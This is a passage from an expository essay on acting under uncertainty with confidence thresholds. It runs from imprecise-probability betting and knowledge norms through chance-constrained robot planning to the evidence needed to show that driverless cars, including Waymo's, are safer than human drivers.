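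Julie would face a similar risk if she bet in advance on the same player in ten matches between the same two opponents. Her chance of losing all ten bets is 0.1% with the players from match A and 30% with those from match C. Someone for whom losing ten bets is more than ten times as bad as losing one could therefore turn down the series with match C's players and still maximize expected utility. If Julie could stop after a loss or two, match C would again look better, since she would learn from the early results which player to back.

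### Two bets that cannot both lose

Judging bets by their worst case raises a problem when bets come in sequence. Suppose someone offers Julie a bet on one player in match C and then, immediately afterwards, the same bet on the other player. One bet must win 110 and the other must lose 100, so taking both guarantees her 10. Yet each bet on its own has a worst-case expected value of −89.5, which seems to imply that she should refuse both.

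Elga (2010), in *Subjective Probabilities should be Sharp*, used a pair of bets like this to argue that a perfectly rational agent must have exact probabilities. Someone who knows that both bets will be offered, and won't learn anything in between, would be foolish to refuse both, because taking both guarantees a gain. An agent with a range of probabilities could avoid this mistake by betting according to the midpoint. But if the evidence for an event supports only a range from 10% to 80%, this would make a ticket that pays \$100 worth exactly \$45. Elga finds it odd that such vague evidence should determine an exact price.

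Sahlin and Weirich defended the worst-case rule in *Unsharp sharpness*, and Elga (2012) withdrew the objection to it in *Errata for Subjective probabilities should be sharp*. If Julie looks ahead, the rule tells her to take the first bet. If she takes it, she will also want the second, because that turns a possible loss into a sure gain of 10. If she refuses it, she will refuse the second as well and end up with nothing. Bradley and Steele (2014), in *Should subjective probabilities be sharp?*, also argue that people without exact probabilities can make reasonable sequences of decisions.

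The reply works only if Julie knows about the second bet in advance, though it is hard to call her irrational for not anticipating an offer nobody mentioned. A worse problem, which Elga notes, is that an agent that follows the worst-case rule will sometimes pay to avoid relevant information, just as the component's owner would pay to avoid a fifth test.

### Higher stakes, more confidence

Gärdenfors and Sahlin let the reliability cutoff depend on the agent's attitude to risk, but they don't formally specify how it should vary from one decision to another. Hill (2013), in *Confidence and decision*, proposes that the higher the stakes, the more confidence an agent should need in a belief before relying on it.

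A regional governor has to decide whether to allow a factory whose fumes would damage nearby maize if the wind carried them there. The experts disagree somewhat, but the governor takes one in 100,000 as a fair upper estimate of the probability and approves the factory. The factory is never built, and the governor is asked to allow genetically modified maize on the same land instead. The pollen is as likely to reach the neighbouring fields as the fumes were, but the benefits and the possible harm are both a thousand times larger. The governor now hesitates to rely on the estimate. An agent that maximizes expected utility would have no reason to hesitate, because multiplying every payoff by a thousand can't change which option is best.

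Hill restates the problem with an urn of a million balls. The governor knows that at least one ball is red and at most 10,000 are. The advisers, who haven't counted, estimate that there are at most ten. The governor can bet on drawing a blue ball at small or large stakes:

| Stakes | If blue | If red | Worst case with at most 10 red | Worst case with at most 10,000 red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small | \$10,000 | −\$1 million | \$9,990 | −\$100 |
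| Large | \$10 million | −\$1 billion | \$9.99 million | −\$100,000 |

A governor who trusts the advisers takes both bets, and one who relies only on what is certain refuses both. Under Hill's rule, the governor may trust the advisers for the small bet but not the large one.

The formal version starts with a set of probability distributions and surrounds it with larger and larger sets. The agent is highly confident in a belief that holds throughout a large set. Hill compares the sets to scientific committees, where a claim has more standing if the whole profession accepts it than if only the leading scientists do. A cautiousness coefficient assigns a larger set to decisions with higher stakes. The agent then applies a rule to that set, which may be the worst-case rule or a requirement that one option be better under every distribution in it. The second rule can leave the agent without a verdict.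 *Incomplete preferences and confidence* (Hill 2016) treats preferences as indeterminate when the agent's confidence doesn't match the stakes, and suggests two ways to choose anyway, one of which relies only on beliefs held with enough confidence.

For a confidence constraint, this means the required confidence rises with the harm a failure could cause. The component's owner might require 90% confidence if a failure would ruin a machine and 99% if it could kill someone, which would raise the number of straight successes needed from four to seven. Hill gives a similar example in which data put the failure probability of a reactor part between 0.0002 and 0.0005 with 95% confidence, and between 0.00005 and 0.00065 with 99% confidence. Under a limit of 0.0006, the part would pass at 95% confidence but fail at 99%.

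If the harm from a failure and the gain from a success grew in the same proportion, Hill's threshold would rise, while the break-even belief that comes from assigning a penalty to failures would stay the same.

Hill also thinks the approach divides the work sensibly between experts, who can say how confident they are in each belief, and policy makers, who can decide how much confidence a decision needs. With a single fixed range of probabilities, nobody can tell whether a wide range reflects thin evidence or a cautious expert. An engineer who reports a posterior of 93.9% and a regulator who sets the threshold at 90% divide the work in the same way.

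Hill's example of the governor assumes, though, that a billion-dollar loss is exactly a thousand times as bad as a million-dollar one. Most people find it worse than that, and ordinary aversion to large losses would be enough to make them refuse the large bet. That aversion may be why the governor's hesitation seems reasonable.

Dividing a decision into parts also causes trouble. A thousand small bets on the same ball add up to the large bet, so a governor who judged each one separately would accept them all and end up with a bet the rule forbids. The natural remedy is to judge each new bet together with the existing ones, so the required confidence rises as they accumulate. But then someone has to decide which bets belong together, and a regulator who licenses one machine at a time may never consider the stakes of the whole fleet.

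### Acting only on what one knows

Some philosophers replace degrees of confidence with knowledge. *How to act on what you know* (Heil 2024) discusses a version in which a person may rely on a claim in deciding what to do if and only if they know it. This fits the way people criticize one another, since "You didn't know the pipe was sound" is a natural complaint even if the pipe holds. The norm could also distinguish between Julie's matches. In match A she arguably knows that each player has about a 50% chance of winning, so she can rely on that. In match C she knows only that her player's chance is either very high or very low.

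In the standard counterexample, which Heil takes from the philosopher Baron Reed, you take part in a study of memory under stress. A correct answer earns a jellybean, a wrong answer brings an extremely painful electric shock, and staying silent has no penalty. The first question asks when Julius Caesar was born. You know Roman history well and are confident, though not certain, that the answer is 100 BC. Suppose this counts as knowledge. If you may rely on it, you should answer, since you would get a jellybean instead of nothing, but hardly anyone thinks answering would be sensible.

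Heil values the jellybean at 1 unit and the shock at −1,000, so answering is worthwhile only if you are more than 99.9% sure. The mistake is to treat a known claim as having probability one, which removes the shock from the calculation. The component's owner made the same mistake by ruling out "bad" when its probability was 10% and valuing the component as if it were certainly good.

Defenders of the norm have several replies. Some say that whether you know something depends on the stakes, so the threat of the shock means you no longer know Caesar's birth date. Many philosophers find this hard to accept, since neither your memory nor your evidence has changed. Timothy Williamson and Moritz Schulz propose that higher stakes require more secure knowledge, for instance knowing that you know. This closely resembles Hill's maxim, with grades of knowledge in place of confidence. Heil says that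 you may still rely on what you know, but that when the stakes are high, relying on it doesn't mean treating it as certain. You then still give some weight to the possibility of a mistake, and the shock is bad enough that silence is the better choice.

A confidence constraint leads to the right choice here as long as the agent's payoffs include the shock. A 90% threshold permits an agent that is 95% confident to answer, but the agent still weighs the 5% chance of a shock and stays silent, because answering has an expected value of about −49. If the shock went to a stranger and the agent's payoffs left it out, the agent would answer to get the jellybean. The threshold would then be the stranger's only protection, and it would have to be 99.9%.

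## A robot choosing a tunnel: a limit on the whole plan or on each decision

A threshold protects a stranger only if it applies when the agent acts. Many planning programs check a limit once, when they draw up the plan, and average over everything the agent might learn later. Ho, Becker and colleagues (2023), in *Recursively-Constrained Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, use a robot in a cave to show what can go wrong. A partially observable Markov decision process is a planning problem in which an agent acts step by step, chance affects what happens, and the agent must rely on its beliefs because it can't see the true state of the world. "Constrained" means the expected cost has a limit, and "recursively" means the limit applies again at each later step.

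### Why the robot enters the rocky tunnel

The cave has two tunnels. Tunnel A brings the higher reward but has a 50% chance of being rocky, while tunnel B is certainly clear. Rocks do 10 units of damage to the robot's wheels, and expected damage may not exceed 5 units. The robot's sensor reports whether A is rocky and is right 80% of the time.

From even odds, a report of rocks raises the probability that A is rocky to 80%, and a clear report lowers it to 20%. The expected damage from entering A is therefore 8 units after a bad report and 2 after a good one. Each report is equally likely, so a robot that enters A regardless expects damage of

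$$0.5 \times 8 + 0.5 \times 2 = 5.$$

This plan just meets the limit, and it earns the most reward because A always gives more than B. So a robot with a limit on the whole plan drives into A even when it is 80% sure of hitting rocks and could take B without any damage. Ho and colleagues call this behaviour stochastic self-destruction.

The plan is allowed because a good report leaves the expected damage 3 units below the limit, which offsets the 3 units of excess after a bad one. The paper says it is allowed because a bad report was improbable beforehand, but with the paper's numbers a bad report comes half the time. Rarer bad reports would make the problem worse. If a bad report came one time in ten and a good one meant no damage at all, the same limit would allow 50 units of expected damage after the bad report.

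With a limit of 4, the robot would behave even more strangely. It would enter A after every good report, which adds 1 unit to the plan's expected damage, and with probability three quarters after a bad report, which adds the other 3. Ho and colleagues prove that a robot never needs to randomize like this if the limit applies at every step.

### Imposing the limit again

Their remedy is to check the limit at every state of belief the plan can reach. Leaving out the discounting of later costs, the robot must satisfy

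$$W(h) + V_C(b) \le 5,$$

where $W(h)$ is the expected damage from the steps it has already taken, given its history $h$, and $V_C(b)$ is the expected damage still to come, given its current belief $b$. After a bad report, entering A would bring the total to 8, so the robot has to take B. After a good report the total is 2 and it may enter A. It still has a 20% chance of 10 units of damage, which a limit on the worst case would forbid.

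Ho and colleagues calculate the loss of reward in a simplified cave. The robot can take a detour that earns 10 and always does 5 units of damage, or it can drive up to the tunnels and get a report. It then earns 12 for going through tunnel A and nothing for turning away. With a limit on the whole plan, the robot drives up and goes through A whatever the report, earning 12. With a limit at every belief, it could go through A only half the time, for an average reward of 6, so it takes the detour and earns 10.

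The stricter limit therefore reduces the reward by a sixth but leaves the expected damage at 5 units. It replaces an even chance of 10 units of damage with a certain 5. That is a bad trade by the robot's own measures of reward and damage, but it could be a good one if 10 units of damage would strand the robot and 5 wouldn't.

Making a new plan after each report would not fully solve the problem. A robot that did this in the simplified cave would notice that A now has an expected damage of 8, and would turn away. But it would already have passed up the detour, because its first plan assumed that it would go through A regardless. *Anytime Probabilistically Constrained Provably Convergent Online Belief Space Planning* points out that checking a limit only at the start makes a robot's predictions about its own future behaviour wrong.

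Ho and colleagues compared the three approaches on several problems. The table gives the average reward, followed by the share of runs in which the expected cost went over the limit:

| Problem | Limit on the whole plan | Whole-plan limit, with replanning | Limit at every belief |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simplified cave | 12.00 (51%) | 6.12 (0%) | 10.00 (0%) |
| Three tunnels | 1.61 (50%) | 1.22 (31%) | 1.03 (0%) |
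| Rock sampling, small | 10.43 (51%) | 1.68 (78%) | 6.52 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, medium | 11.98 (41%) | 9.64 (18%) | 11.77 (0%) |
| Rock sampling, large | 10.78 (36%) | 11.17 (20%) | 6.61 (0%) |

In the three-tunnel problem, the tunnel with the highest reward has an 80% chance of rocks. The robot with a limit on the whole plan took it about half the time even after seeing that it was rocky, while the robot with a limit on each decision never took it. The stricter limit did make the robot safer on average in this problem, cutting average damage from 1.01 to 0.44, but it also reduced the reward by 36%.

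The losses in the rock-sampling problems, where a rover decides which rocks to examine, range from 2% to 39%. The algorithm, rather than the limit, may cause some of this loss. When Ho and colleagues raised the limit so high that it had no effect, their method earned 14.9 on the medium problem in five minutes, while a standard solver earned 23.9. Their method did as well as the standard solver on the small problem and the three tunnels, so the limit is a more likely cause of the losses there.

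### Confidence constraints apply to each decision

A confidence constraint is a limit of the second kind, because it has to hold after every test record $h$ that leads the owner to use the component. The corresponding limit on the whole plan would apply only to the average over those records:

$$P(\text{good} \mid \text{used}) = \sum_h P(h \mid \text{used})\,P(\text{good} \mid h) \ge 0.9.$$

Suppose the owner gives each component four tests. Components that pass all four are 93.9% likely to be good, which is more than the averaged rule requires. The owner could therefore also use 18% of the components that failed one test and still satisfy the rule, although each of these is 87% likely to be bad. With the payoffs of the ten-day game, the owner would want to do this, because even these components earn a little on average. A confidence constraint forbids using them.

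Free evidence can make the agent worse off under a limit on each decision, as the component's fifth test did. This can't happen under a limit on the whole plan, because a plan that ignores the evidence has the same expected cost as before and is therefore still allowed.

In the original cave, suppose the reward is 12 for tunnel A and 6 for tunnel B. Without a sensor, the robot may enter A under either limit, because A's expected damage is exactly 5. Under a limit at every belief, a free sensor would send the robot into B half the time and lower its expected reward from 12 to 9. The robot would therefore prefer not to have the sensor, even though using it would cut the expected damage from 5 to 1. Under a limit on the whole plan, the robot would get a reward of 12 with or without the sensor.

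The climate planner's aversion to information would also disappear if the 50% limit applied to the whole plan. After learning the climate's true sensitivity, the planner could choose the cheapest successful policy if it was 2 or 3°C, or the cheapest policy overall if it was 4°C, knowingly missing the target. The average cost would fall from 2 to 1.33, and the overall risk would stay at one third. But a planner who gives up on the target as soon as it looks expensive is acting like the robot that drives into the rocks.

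So both limits can lead to odd behaviour. But a regulator who sees one decision at a time has little choice but to limit each decision, because a limit on the whole plan can allow a dangerous action on the basis of a good outcome that didn't happen. For example, it could allow the use of a component that has just failed a test because the component might have passed, even though that possibility does nothing to protect the people nearby.

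### Searching only through safe actions

Unlike the ten-day game, most robot planning problems are too large to solve exactly. A robot's belief covers every position it might be in, and its sensors can return infinitely many readings. Planning programs therefore examine a sample of possible futures. They build a tree in which each branch is an action followed by a possible reading, leading to a new belief. They often represent a belief as a few hundred guesses at the robot's position, called particles. If 480 of 500 particles lie outside the obstacles, the program estimates a 96% probability that the robot is safe.

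A program can check every candidate path when there are only a few. In *Online Hybrid-Belief POMDP with Coupled Semantic-Geometric Models* (2025), a robot is unsure what kinds of objects surround it and therefore which areas are unsafe. At each step it receives a list of short paths to its goal, discards any with less than a 95% probability of being safe, and chooses the best of those left.

Andrey Zhitnikov and Vadim Indelman apply the same idea throughout the tree. In their *Anytime* paper, the program checks each new belief when adding it to the tree. If the probability of safety is below the threshold, the program deletes the action that led to that belief and everything that follows from that action.

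The program then has to correct the values of earlier actions, because each value is an average over the futures tried so far. Suppose it has tried ten futures after some action. In four, the robot took a dangerous shortcut and earned 20, and in the other six it took a safe route and earned 5. The average is 11, but once the shortcut is ruled out, the action is worth only 5. Without the correction, the robot might choose the action to reach a shortcut it will never be allowed to take, which is the same mistake as driving up to the tunnels in the simplified cave.

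The program also checks the belief after each action but before the reading. The probability of safety at that point is the average of the probabilities after each possible reading. If this average is 94% and the threshold is 95%, at least one reading must lead to a belief below the threshold, so the program can delete the action without sampling any readings. An average above 95% can still include a probability below the threshold, so in that case the program has to check the beliefs that follow the readings.

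A slightly looser rule lets a small share of futures break the limit. *Risk Aware Adaptive Belief-dependent Probabilistically Constrained Continuous POMDP Planning* shows how to save time under such a rule. If the program is set to sample 100 futures and at most 10 may be unsafe, it can accept an action as soon as 90 are found safe and reject it as soon as 11 are found unsafe. If none may be unsafe, it can reject the action after one unsafe future but must check all 100 to accept it.

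These methods guarantee safety only for the futures in the tree, and only to the extent that the robot's beliefs are accurate. The strictest rule also needs a bound on the robot's movement errors. If these errors followed a normal distribution, any action would have a tiny chance of ending in an obstacle, and a long enough search would delete every action. Zhitnikov and Indelman therefore exclude errors larger than the robot could physically make.

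*Safety-critical Control Under Partial Observability* (2026) describes a more general problem with handling safety and reward in one search. Staying safe often requires very frequent decisions, while earning a high reward requires planning far ahead in larger steps.

### Learning to estimate the risk

Another approach is to train a neural network to estimate the risk, so the program doesn't have to simulate each future to its end. Moss, Jamgochian and colleagues (2024), in *ConstrainedZero*, train one on simulated runs, each marked as a failure or a success. Given the mean and spread of a belief, the network estimates the expected reward, suggests actions and predicts the probability of failure. The program combines the chance $p$ of failing now with the predicted chance $p'$ of failing later:

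$$p + (1-p)\,p'.$$

For example, a 1% risk now and a 2% risk later combine to a total risk of 2.98%. The search then chooses among the actions whose total risk is within a threshold.

During the search, the threshold rises when an action's estimated risk is above it and falls when the risk is below it. With a target of 1%, each rise is 99 times as large as each fall. The threshold used for choosing actions can exceed the target but never drops below it, and the program always leaves at least one action available.

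Moss and colleagues tested the method on three simulated tasks, with 100 runs each. In the first, a robot has to stop near a certain point but can tell accurately where it is only near a distant light. In the second, an aircraft has to avoid a collision, and in the third, an operator has to store carbon dioxide underground without leaks.

| Task | Target failure rate | Adaptive threshold: failures | Reward | Fixed threshold: failures | Reward |
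|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stopping near a point | 1% | 1% | 13.07 | 66% | 27.47 |
| Avoiding a collision | 1% | 0% | −0.74 | 3% | −1.00 |
| Storing carbon dioxide | 5% | 5% | 2.62 | 69% | 6.18 |

The fixed threshold led to more failures than the one that can loosen, probably because the program gives every action a score of zero when all of them are above the fixed threshold. A slightly risky action then scores the same as a disastrous one, whereas the adaptive version still rules out the worst actions.

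The failure rates are less certain than they look, since one failure in 100 runs is compatible with a true rate of about 5%. The *Anytime* paper also objects that nobody knows how far the network's errors would grow if real conditions differed from the simulations.

Moss and colleagues also compared their method with BetaZero, an older method that subtracts a penalty for each failure. On the stopping task, they tried penalties from 10 to 1,000, and none gave as good a combination of safety and reward as setting a 1% target.

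### When every action breaks the limit

The component's owner can always leave it alone, but for a controller that gives insulin, doing nothing can also be dangerous. In *Action-Conditioned Risk Gating for Safety-Critical Control under Partial Observability*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe a controller that predicts the near-term risk of each possible dose from the patient's recent history, without tracking a full belief about the patient's state. It rules out doses whose predicted risk is above a threshold and picks the best of the rest. If no dose qualifies, it gives the one with the lowest predicted risk.

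In a two-week test on ten virtual patients in each age group, the new controller kept blood sugar in the target range 82.0% of the time for adults and 71.6% for adolescents. A planner that tracked beliefs did worse by 7.6% for adults and 14.7% for adolescents, and took more than nine times as long to run. It was better at preventing low blood sugar in adolescents, but their blood sugar was high for much more of the time. Low blood sugar is usually the more urgent danger, so more time in the target range doesn't by itself make the new controller safer.

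Pariente and Indelman (2026), in *Risk-Averse Online POMDP Planning via CVaR of the Immediate Cost*, raise the cost of dangerous actions instead of forbidding them, so the robot always has a permitted action. At each step, their planner replaces an action's average cost with its average cost over the worst part of the current belief. After a good report, the cost of tunnel A averages 2 over all the possibilities, 4 over the worst half and 10 over the worst fifth. Existing planners can use the method by changing only how they calculate costs. As with any penalty for failure, a large enough reward can still lead the robot to enter the tunnel.

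## Driverless cars: miles of evidence and the cost of waiting

The most direct way to test a driverless car is to drive it among other people, so collecting evidence of its safety is itself risky, unlike testing a component on a bench or simulating a robot's trip through a dangerous tunnel. Keeping the car off the road can also lead to deaths, if it would have driven more safely than the people it replaces.

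### 275 million miles without a death

Kalra and Paddock, in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report from the research organisation RAND, calculated how far driverless cars would have to drive to show that they are no deadlier than human drivers. American road traffic killed 32,719 people in 2013, or 1.09 for every 100 million miles. If a car gets through each mile without a death with probability $R$, and the miles are independent, it gets through $n$ miles with probability $R^n$. For 95% confidence, a car at the human rate must have only a 5% chance of getting that far:

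$$R^n = 0.05, \qquad n = \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln(1 - 1.09 \times 10^{-8})} \approx 275 \text{ million miles}.$$

A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need 12.5 years to cover the required distance. If they were exactly as dangerous as human drivers, they would kill three people on average in that time.

The number of miles needed depends on the confidence required. It rises to 422 million for 99% confidence and drops to 64 million for 50%, which Kalra and Paddock say the car industry sometimes uses for components. It also depends on the human fatality rate, which *Risk Assessment of Autonomous Driving* (2026) puts at between 1.1 and 1.4 per 100 million miles in America since 2014. At 1.4, the cars would need only 214 million miles, because a higher human fatality rate is easier to match.

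A death during the test raises the requirement. The cars now need enough miles that a fleet at the human rate would have had a 5% chance of at most one death. If $m$ is the number of deaths expected at the human rate, then

$$e^{-m}(1 + m) = 0.05,$$

which gives $m = 4.74$ and 435 million miles. A second death raises it to 578 million.

These figures assume that the tester fixes the distance in advance. A company that drives 275 million miles, has one death and then continues to 435 million gets two chances to pass. Cars with the same death rate as human drivers would pass at one of the two distances 7.6% of the time instead of 5%. This is the optional stopping problem from the component game, and here it does matter, because this kind of confidence is based on how often a procedure gives the wrong answer.

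Many cars that are safer than human drivers would fail the original test:

| Fatality rate compared with human drivers | Chance of 275 million miles without a death |
|---|---|
| The same | 5% |
| 20% lower | 9% |
| 50% lower | 22% |
| 90% lower | 74% |
| 99% lower | 97% |

A company whose cars are 20% safer would therefore have to drive much further, so that luck averages out. If the human rate is $\lambda_0$ and the cars' true rate is $\lambda$, Kalra and Paddock's formula for an 80% chance of proving the cars safer, with 95% confidence, is

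$$n = \lambda \left(\frac{1.645 + 0.842}{\lambda_0 - \lambda}\right)^2.$$

The two numbers on top come from the normal distribution, one for the 95% and the other for the 80%. For a 20% improvement the answer is 11 billion miles, which would take the hundred cars about 500 years. For 10% it is 51 billion, and for 5% it is 215 billion. Kalra and Paddock conclude that companies can't establish the safety of their cars by test driving alone.

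### Starting from partial confidence

The calculation behind the 275 million miles uses only a car's mileage and crashes. Nobody would put a car on the road without other reasons to expect it to be safe, such as simulations or a simple backup system that can stop it. An engineer can use Bayes' rule to account for those reasons, but normally has to supply a complete prior, which gives a probability for every possible fatality rate. The engineer will probably choose a convenient curve, and when the cars have had few or no fatal crashes, the result depends heavily on that choice.

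*Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (Zhao, Salako and colleagues, 2020) uses conservative Bayesian inference, in which the assessor states only a partial prior belief, such as 90% confidence that the cars are at least a hundred times safer than human drivers. Many priors fit that statement, and the method finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim the assessor wants to make.

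Suppose the claim is that the fatality rate is at most $p$, the human rate. The assessor has confidence $\theta$ that the rate meets a stricter goal $\epsilon$, which is a hundredth of $p$. If nobody has died, the least favourable prior has only two possible rates. It puts the probability $\theta$ exactly at $\epsilon$, the worst rate that still meets the goal. It puts the rest just above $p$, because a car that barely misses the claim is the hardest to tell from a safe one. After $n$ miles without a death, the posterior confidence is

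$$\frac{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\epsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}.$$

Setting this equal to 0.95 and solving for $n$ gives

$$n \approx \frac{1}{p - \epsilon} \ln\left(\frac{0.95}{0.05} \cdot \frac{1-\theta}{\theta}\right).$$

For $\theta = 0.9$ the logarithm is 0.747 and the answer is 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. An assessor with only 10% prior confidence would need 476 million miles. The table adds the requirement after one death, calculated from the same theorem:

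| Prior confidence in the goal | Miles needed with no deaths | Miles needed with one death |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 476 million | 1.96 billion |
| 50% | 273 million | 1.76 billion |
| 90% | 69 million | 1.56 billion |

One death removes most of the advantage of strong prior confidence. Once someone has died, the least favourable prior changes to one in which cars that meet the goal are as safe as any car could be. Zhao and colleagues set that limit at one death per $10^{15}$ miles, to allow for things like a burst tyre. A death would be almost unbelievable for such a car, so it is strong evidence for the unsafe alternative. If the limit were one death per $10^{11}$ miles, the requirement would fall from 1.56 billion miles to about 710 million. The choice of limit hardly matters until someone dies, but then it can more than double the requirement, which is uncomfortable because the limit is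 so hard to estimate.

"95% confidence" means different things in the two methods. RAND's figure is frequentist. If the cars were deadlier than human drivers, they would have had at most a 5% chance of driving 275 million miles without a death. This limits the share of unsafe designs that pass. A Bayesian 95% is the probability that this design is safe enough, given its record. After the same 275 million miles without a death, an assessor who started with 10% confidence can reach only 68%, while one who started with 90% can reach 99.4%.

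A confidence constraint requires the Bayesian figure, so a regulator can't enforce one by counting miles alone. The regulator also has to judge the prior, and a company has a strong incentive to state a high one. As with the component, a threshold protects much less if the prior is wrong. Conservative inference removes the hidden assumptions about the shape of the prior, but the regulator still needs a basis for the 90%.

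### The cost of waiting for better cars

The component's threshold implied a dollar price for failure. With driverless cars, the harms don't need to be converted into dollars to be compared, because releasing the cars too early and releasing them too late both lead to deaths.

Suppose driverless cars took over a tenth of American driving and were either 10% safer than human drivers or 10% more dangerous. They would save about 330 lives a year in the first case and cause about 330 more deaths a year in the second. A regulator that counted all deaths equally would release them once it was more than 50% confident that they were safer. Waiting for 95% confidence makes sense only if a death from releasing the cars counts 19 times as much as one from holding them back.

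The harm from driverless cars could, however, be much larger than the benefit. At best they would prevent every road death, but they might be ten times as deadly as human drivers. Testing that possibility takes relatively few miles, because 27.5 million without a death are enough to reject it with 95% confidence.

Nidhi Kalra and David Groves modelled the choice over several decades in a 2017 report. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017) describes two of their 500 scenarios:

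| | Early release | Late release |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Safety at release, compared with human drivers | 10% safer | nearly perfect |
| Years until the cars drive 80% of all miles | 40 | 30 |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

In the early-release scenario, the cars improve with use and are about 90% safer than human drivers by 2035. Waiting therefore leads to about half a million more deaths, even though people adopt the later, better cars faster. Early release saves more lives in the long run in all 500 scenarios, and in the short run in most of them.

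The dates explain much of the gap. Early release gives the country nearly perfect cars by 2035, while late release delays them until 2040. Kalra and Groves assume that cars learn mainly by driving, so a small test fleet improves slowly. If simulation and test fleets could produce the same cars by 2030, waiting would do far less harm. The model works out the consequences of whatever the user assumes. RAND says in its documentation that the model doesn't predict how fast people will adopt the cars or how fast the cars will improve.

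The model also treats the cars' safety as known. It compares a lenient standard with a strict one but leaves out how sure a regulator must be that the cars meet either. By the formula in Kalra and Paddock's report, proving from death counts that cars are 10% safer would take 51 billion miles. A large improvement is easier to prove, so a regulator that adopted the lenient standard and insisted on 95% confidence would probably delay the cars longer than one that adopted the strict standard. Kalra acknowledged when the report came out that there was no accepted way to tell whether a model of car had reached a given level of safety.

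Another omission is public anger. Kalra warned that a backlash against a crash could halt the industry, and that the right standard probably lies between slightly better than average and nearly perfect. The report, as quoted in Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* (2017), also ends by suggesting a middle ground. This suggestion is a judgement about politics, since the model's own results support early release. RAND disclosed that Kalra's spouse was president of the driverless-vehicle company Nuro, and said this had no influence on the work.

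Phil Koopman, a longtime critic of the industry's safety claims, objects to the standard itself. He argues in *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* that fewer deaths overall is only the starting point for discussing what is "safe enough". Total deaths could fall, for instance, while the risk rises for pedestrians, who never chose to ride in the cars.

A regulator can also release the cars gradually. Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, in *How to reason about Risk, given Inevitable Doubt*, show why the early period deserves special care. Suppose engineers claim that a system fails once in a billion uses and are 99% sure of it, but that if they are wrong it could fail once in a thousand. The overall chance of failure on the next use could then be as high as

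$$0.99 \times 10^{-9} + 0.01 \times 10^{-3} \approx 10^{-5},$$

ten thousand times the claimed figure. Almost all of it comes from the 1% chance that the claim is wrong, so claiming an even lower failure rate wouldn't help. Use without accidents does help, because it makes the bad case less believable. Bishop and colleagues therefore favour deploying new systems in small numbers at first.

If driverless cars were ten times as deadly as human drivers, they would kill about 30 people over 275 million miles, but nearly 33,000 a year if they did a tenth of all American driving.

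### What Waymo's cars have shown

Waymo, which began as Google's driverless car project, has released its cars city by city. By the end of June 2026 they had driven 271.3 million miles with nobody at the wheel, almost exactly the distance in RAND's calculation. Waymo compares their crashes with those of human drivers on surface streets in the same areas, regardless of who was at fault:

| Crashes | Reduction compared with human drivers |
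|---|---|
| Any reported injury | 82% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 86% |
| Serious injury or death | 95% |

The evidence on injuries is ample. Waymo's figures imply about 180 injury crashes where human drivers would have had more than 1,000, a gap far too large to be due to chance. The reductions for pedestrians and cyclists also suggest that the cars aren't protecting passengers by endangering other people.

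Waymo produced these figures itself, but others have reached similar results. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, which American insurers fund, studied about 50 million driverless miles. Its *Waymo’s driverless cars crash less often than people* reports 81% fewer injury crashes and 68% fewer crashes overall. The overall figure ranged from 76% fewer crashes in Phoenix to 4% more in Austin, where the sample was small. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) cites an analysis of insurance claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo's cars had 92% fewer injury claims than human drivers in general and 90% fewer than drivers of recent cars with modern safety aids, so newer vehicles explain little of the advantage.

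Waymo leaves out of the comparison any crash in which nothing touches its own car, because police records of human drivers work the same way. Understanding AI's *Human drivers keep crashing into Waymos* describes an SUV on a freeway that tried to drive around a Waymo and hit a pickup truck, which fell more than 15 feet onto the road below. A car that provokes crashes like this among the vehicles around it would look safer than it is.

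The evidence on deaths is much thinner. Waymo's published comparison groups them with serious injuries. The figures imply about three such crashes where human drivers would have had 58. If the benchmark for human drivers is right, Waymo's true rate is very likely at least 85% lower, even allowing for chance. But most crashes in this category aren't fatal, so the reduction in deaths alone could be larger or smaller.

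At the 2013 rate, human drivers would be expected to have about three deaths in 271.3 million miles. A record with no deaths would therefore fall just short of RAND's 95% standard, and a record with one death would need another 164 million miles to meet it. The national rate is also a poor benchmark for Waymo because it includes rural roads, freeways, trucks and motorcycles. An assessor could reasonably use the injury record to justify strong prior confidence about deaths, but could not then count the same miles again as the test.

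Waymo (2026) had reported just over 220 million miles by the end of March, and its cars drove about 50 million more in the following three months. At that pace, another 275 million would take less than a year and a half. RAND was right that companies couldn't collect this much evidence before release, and Waymo collected it by carrying passengers. A regulator that required 275 million miles before release would have limited Waymo to tests with a human ready to take over, which provide less evidence of how the cars behave alone.

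Waymo's history is also evidence against the assumption that cars need wide use to become safe. According to *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (2026), an earlier comparison found 80% fewer injury crashes after only 7.1 million miles. Kalra and Groves's study also considered stricter standards of 75% and 90% safer than human drivers. At least for injuries, Waymo's cars met the 75% standard while they were still a tiny share of traffic. This weakens the case for releasing cars that are only 10% safer, because waiting for a much better car need not take 20 years. Delay still does harm, though. Americans drive about 3 trillion miles a year, and at its recent pace Waymo accounts for less than 0.01% of them, so nearly all the lives that such cars might save are still being lost.

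### From city streets to freeways

Evidence from one place may not apply in another, just as trials at room temperature may not show whether a component survives frost. Zhao and colleagues work through a case in which cars have driven 69 million miles in city A without a death. That is enough for 95% confidence there, given 90% prior confidence that they meet the goal. The company now wants to use them in city B. The number of further miles without a death depends on how sure the assessor is that B is no more dangerous for the cars than A:

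| Confidence that B is no more dangerous | Miles needed in B |
|---|---|
| 100% | 0 |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

A 1% doubt requires 19 million miles, and a 20% doubt requires more evidence in B than was needed in A. Past a certain point, further good results in A increase the number of miles needed in B. This is because the least favourable prior includes the possibility that the cars are nearly perfect in A and just below standard in B, and a spotless record in A makes that possibility more probable. A company facing this rule might prefer to stop counting its miles in A, much as the component's owner preferred to skip a free test.

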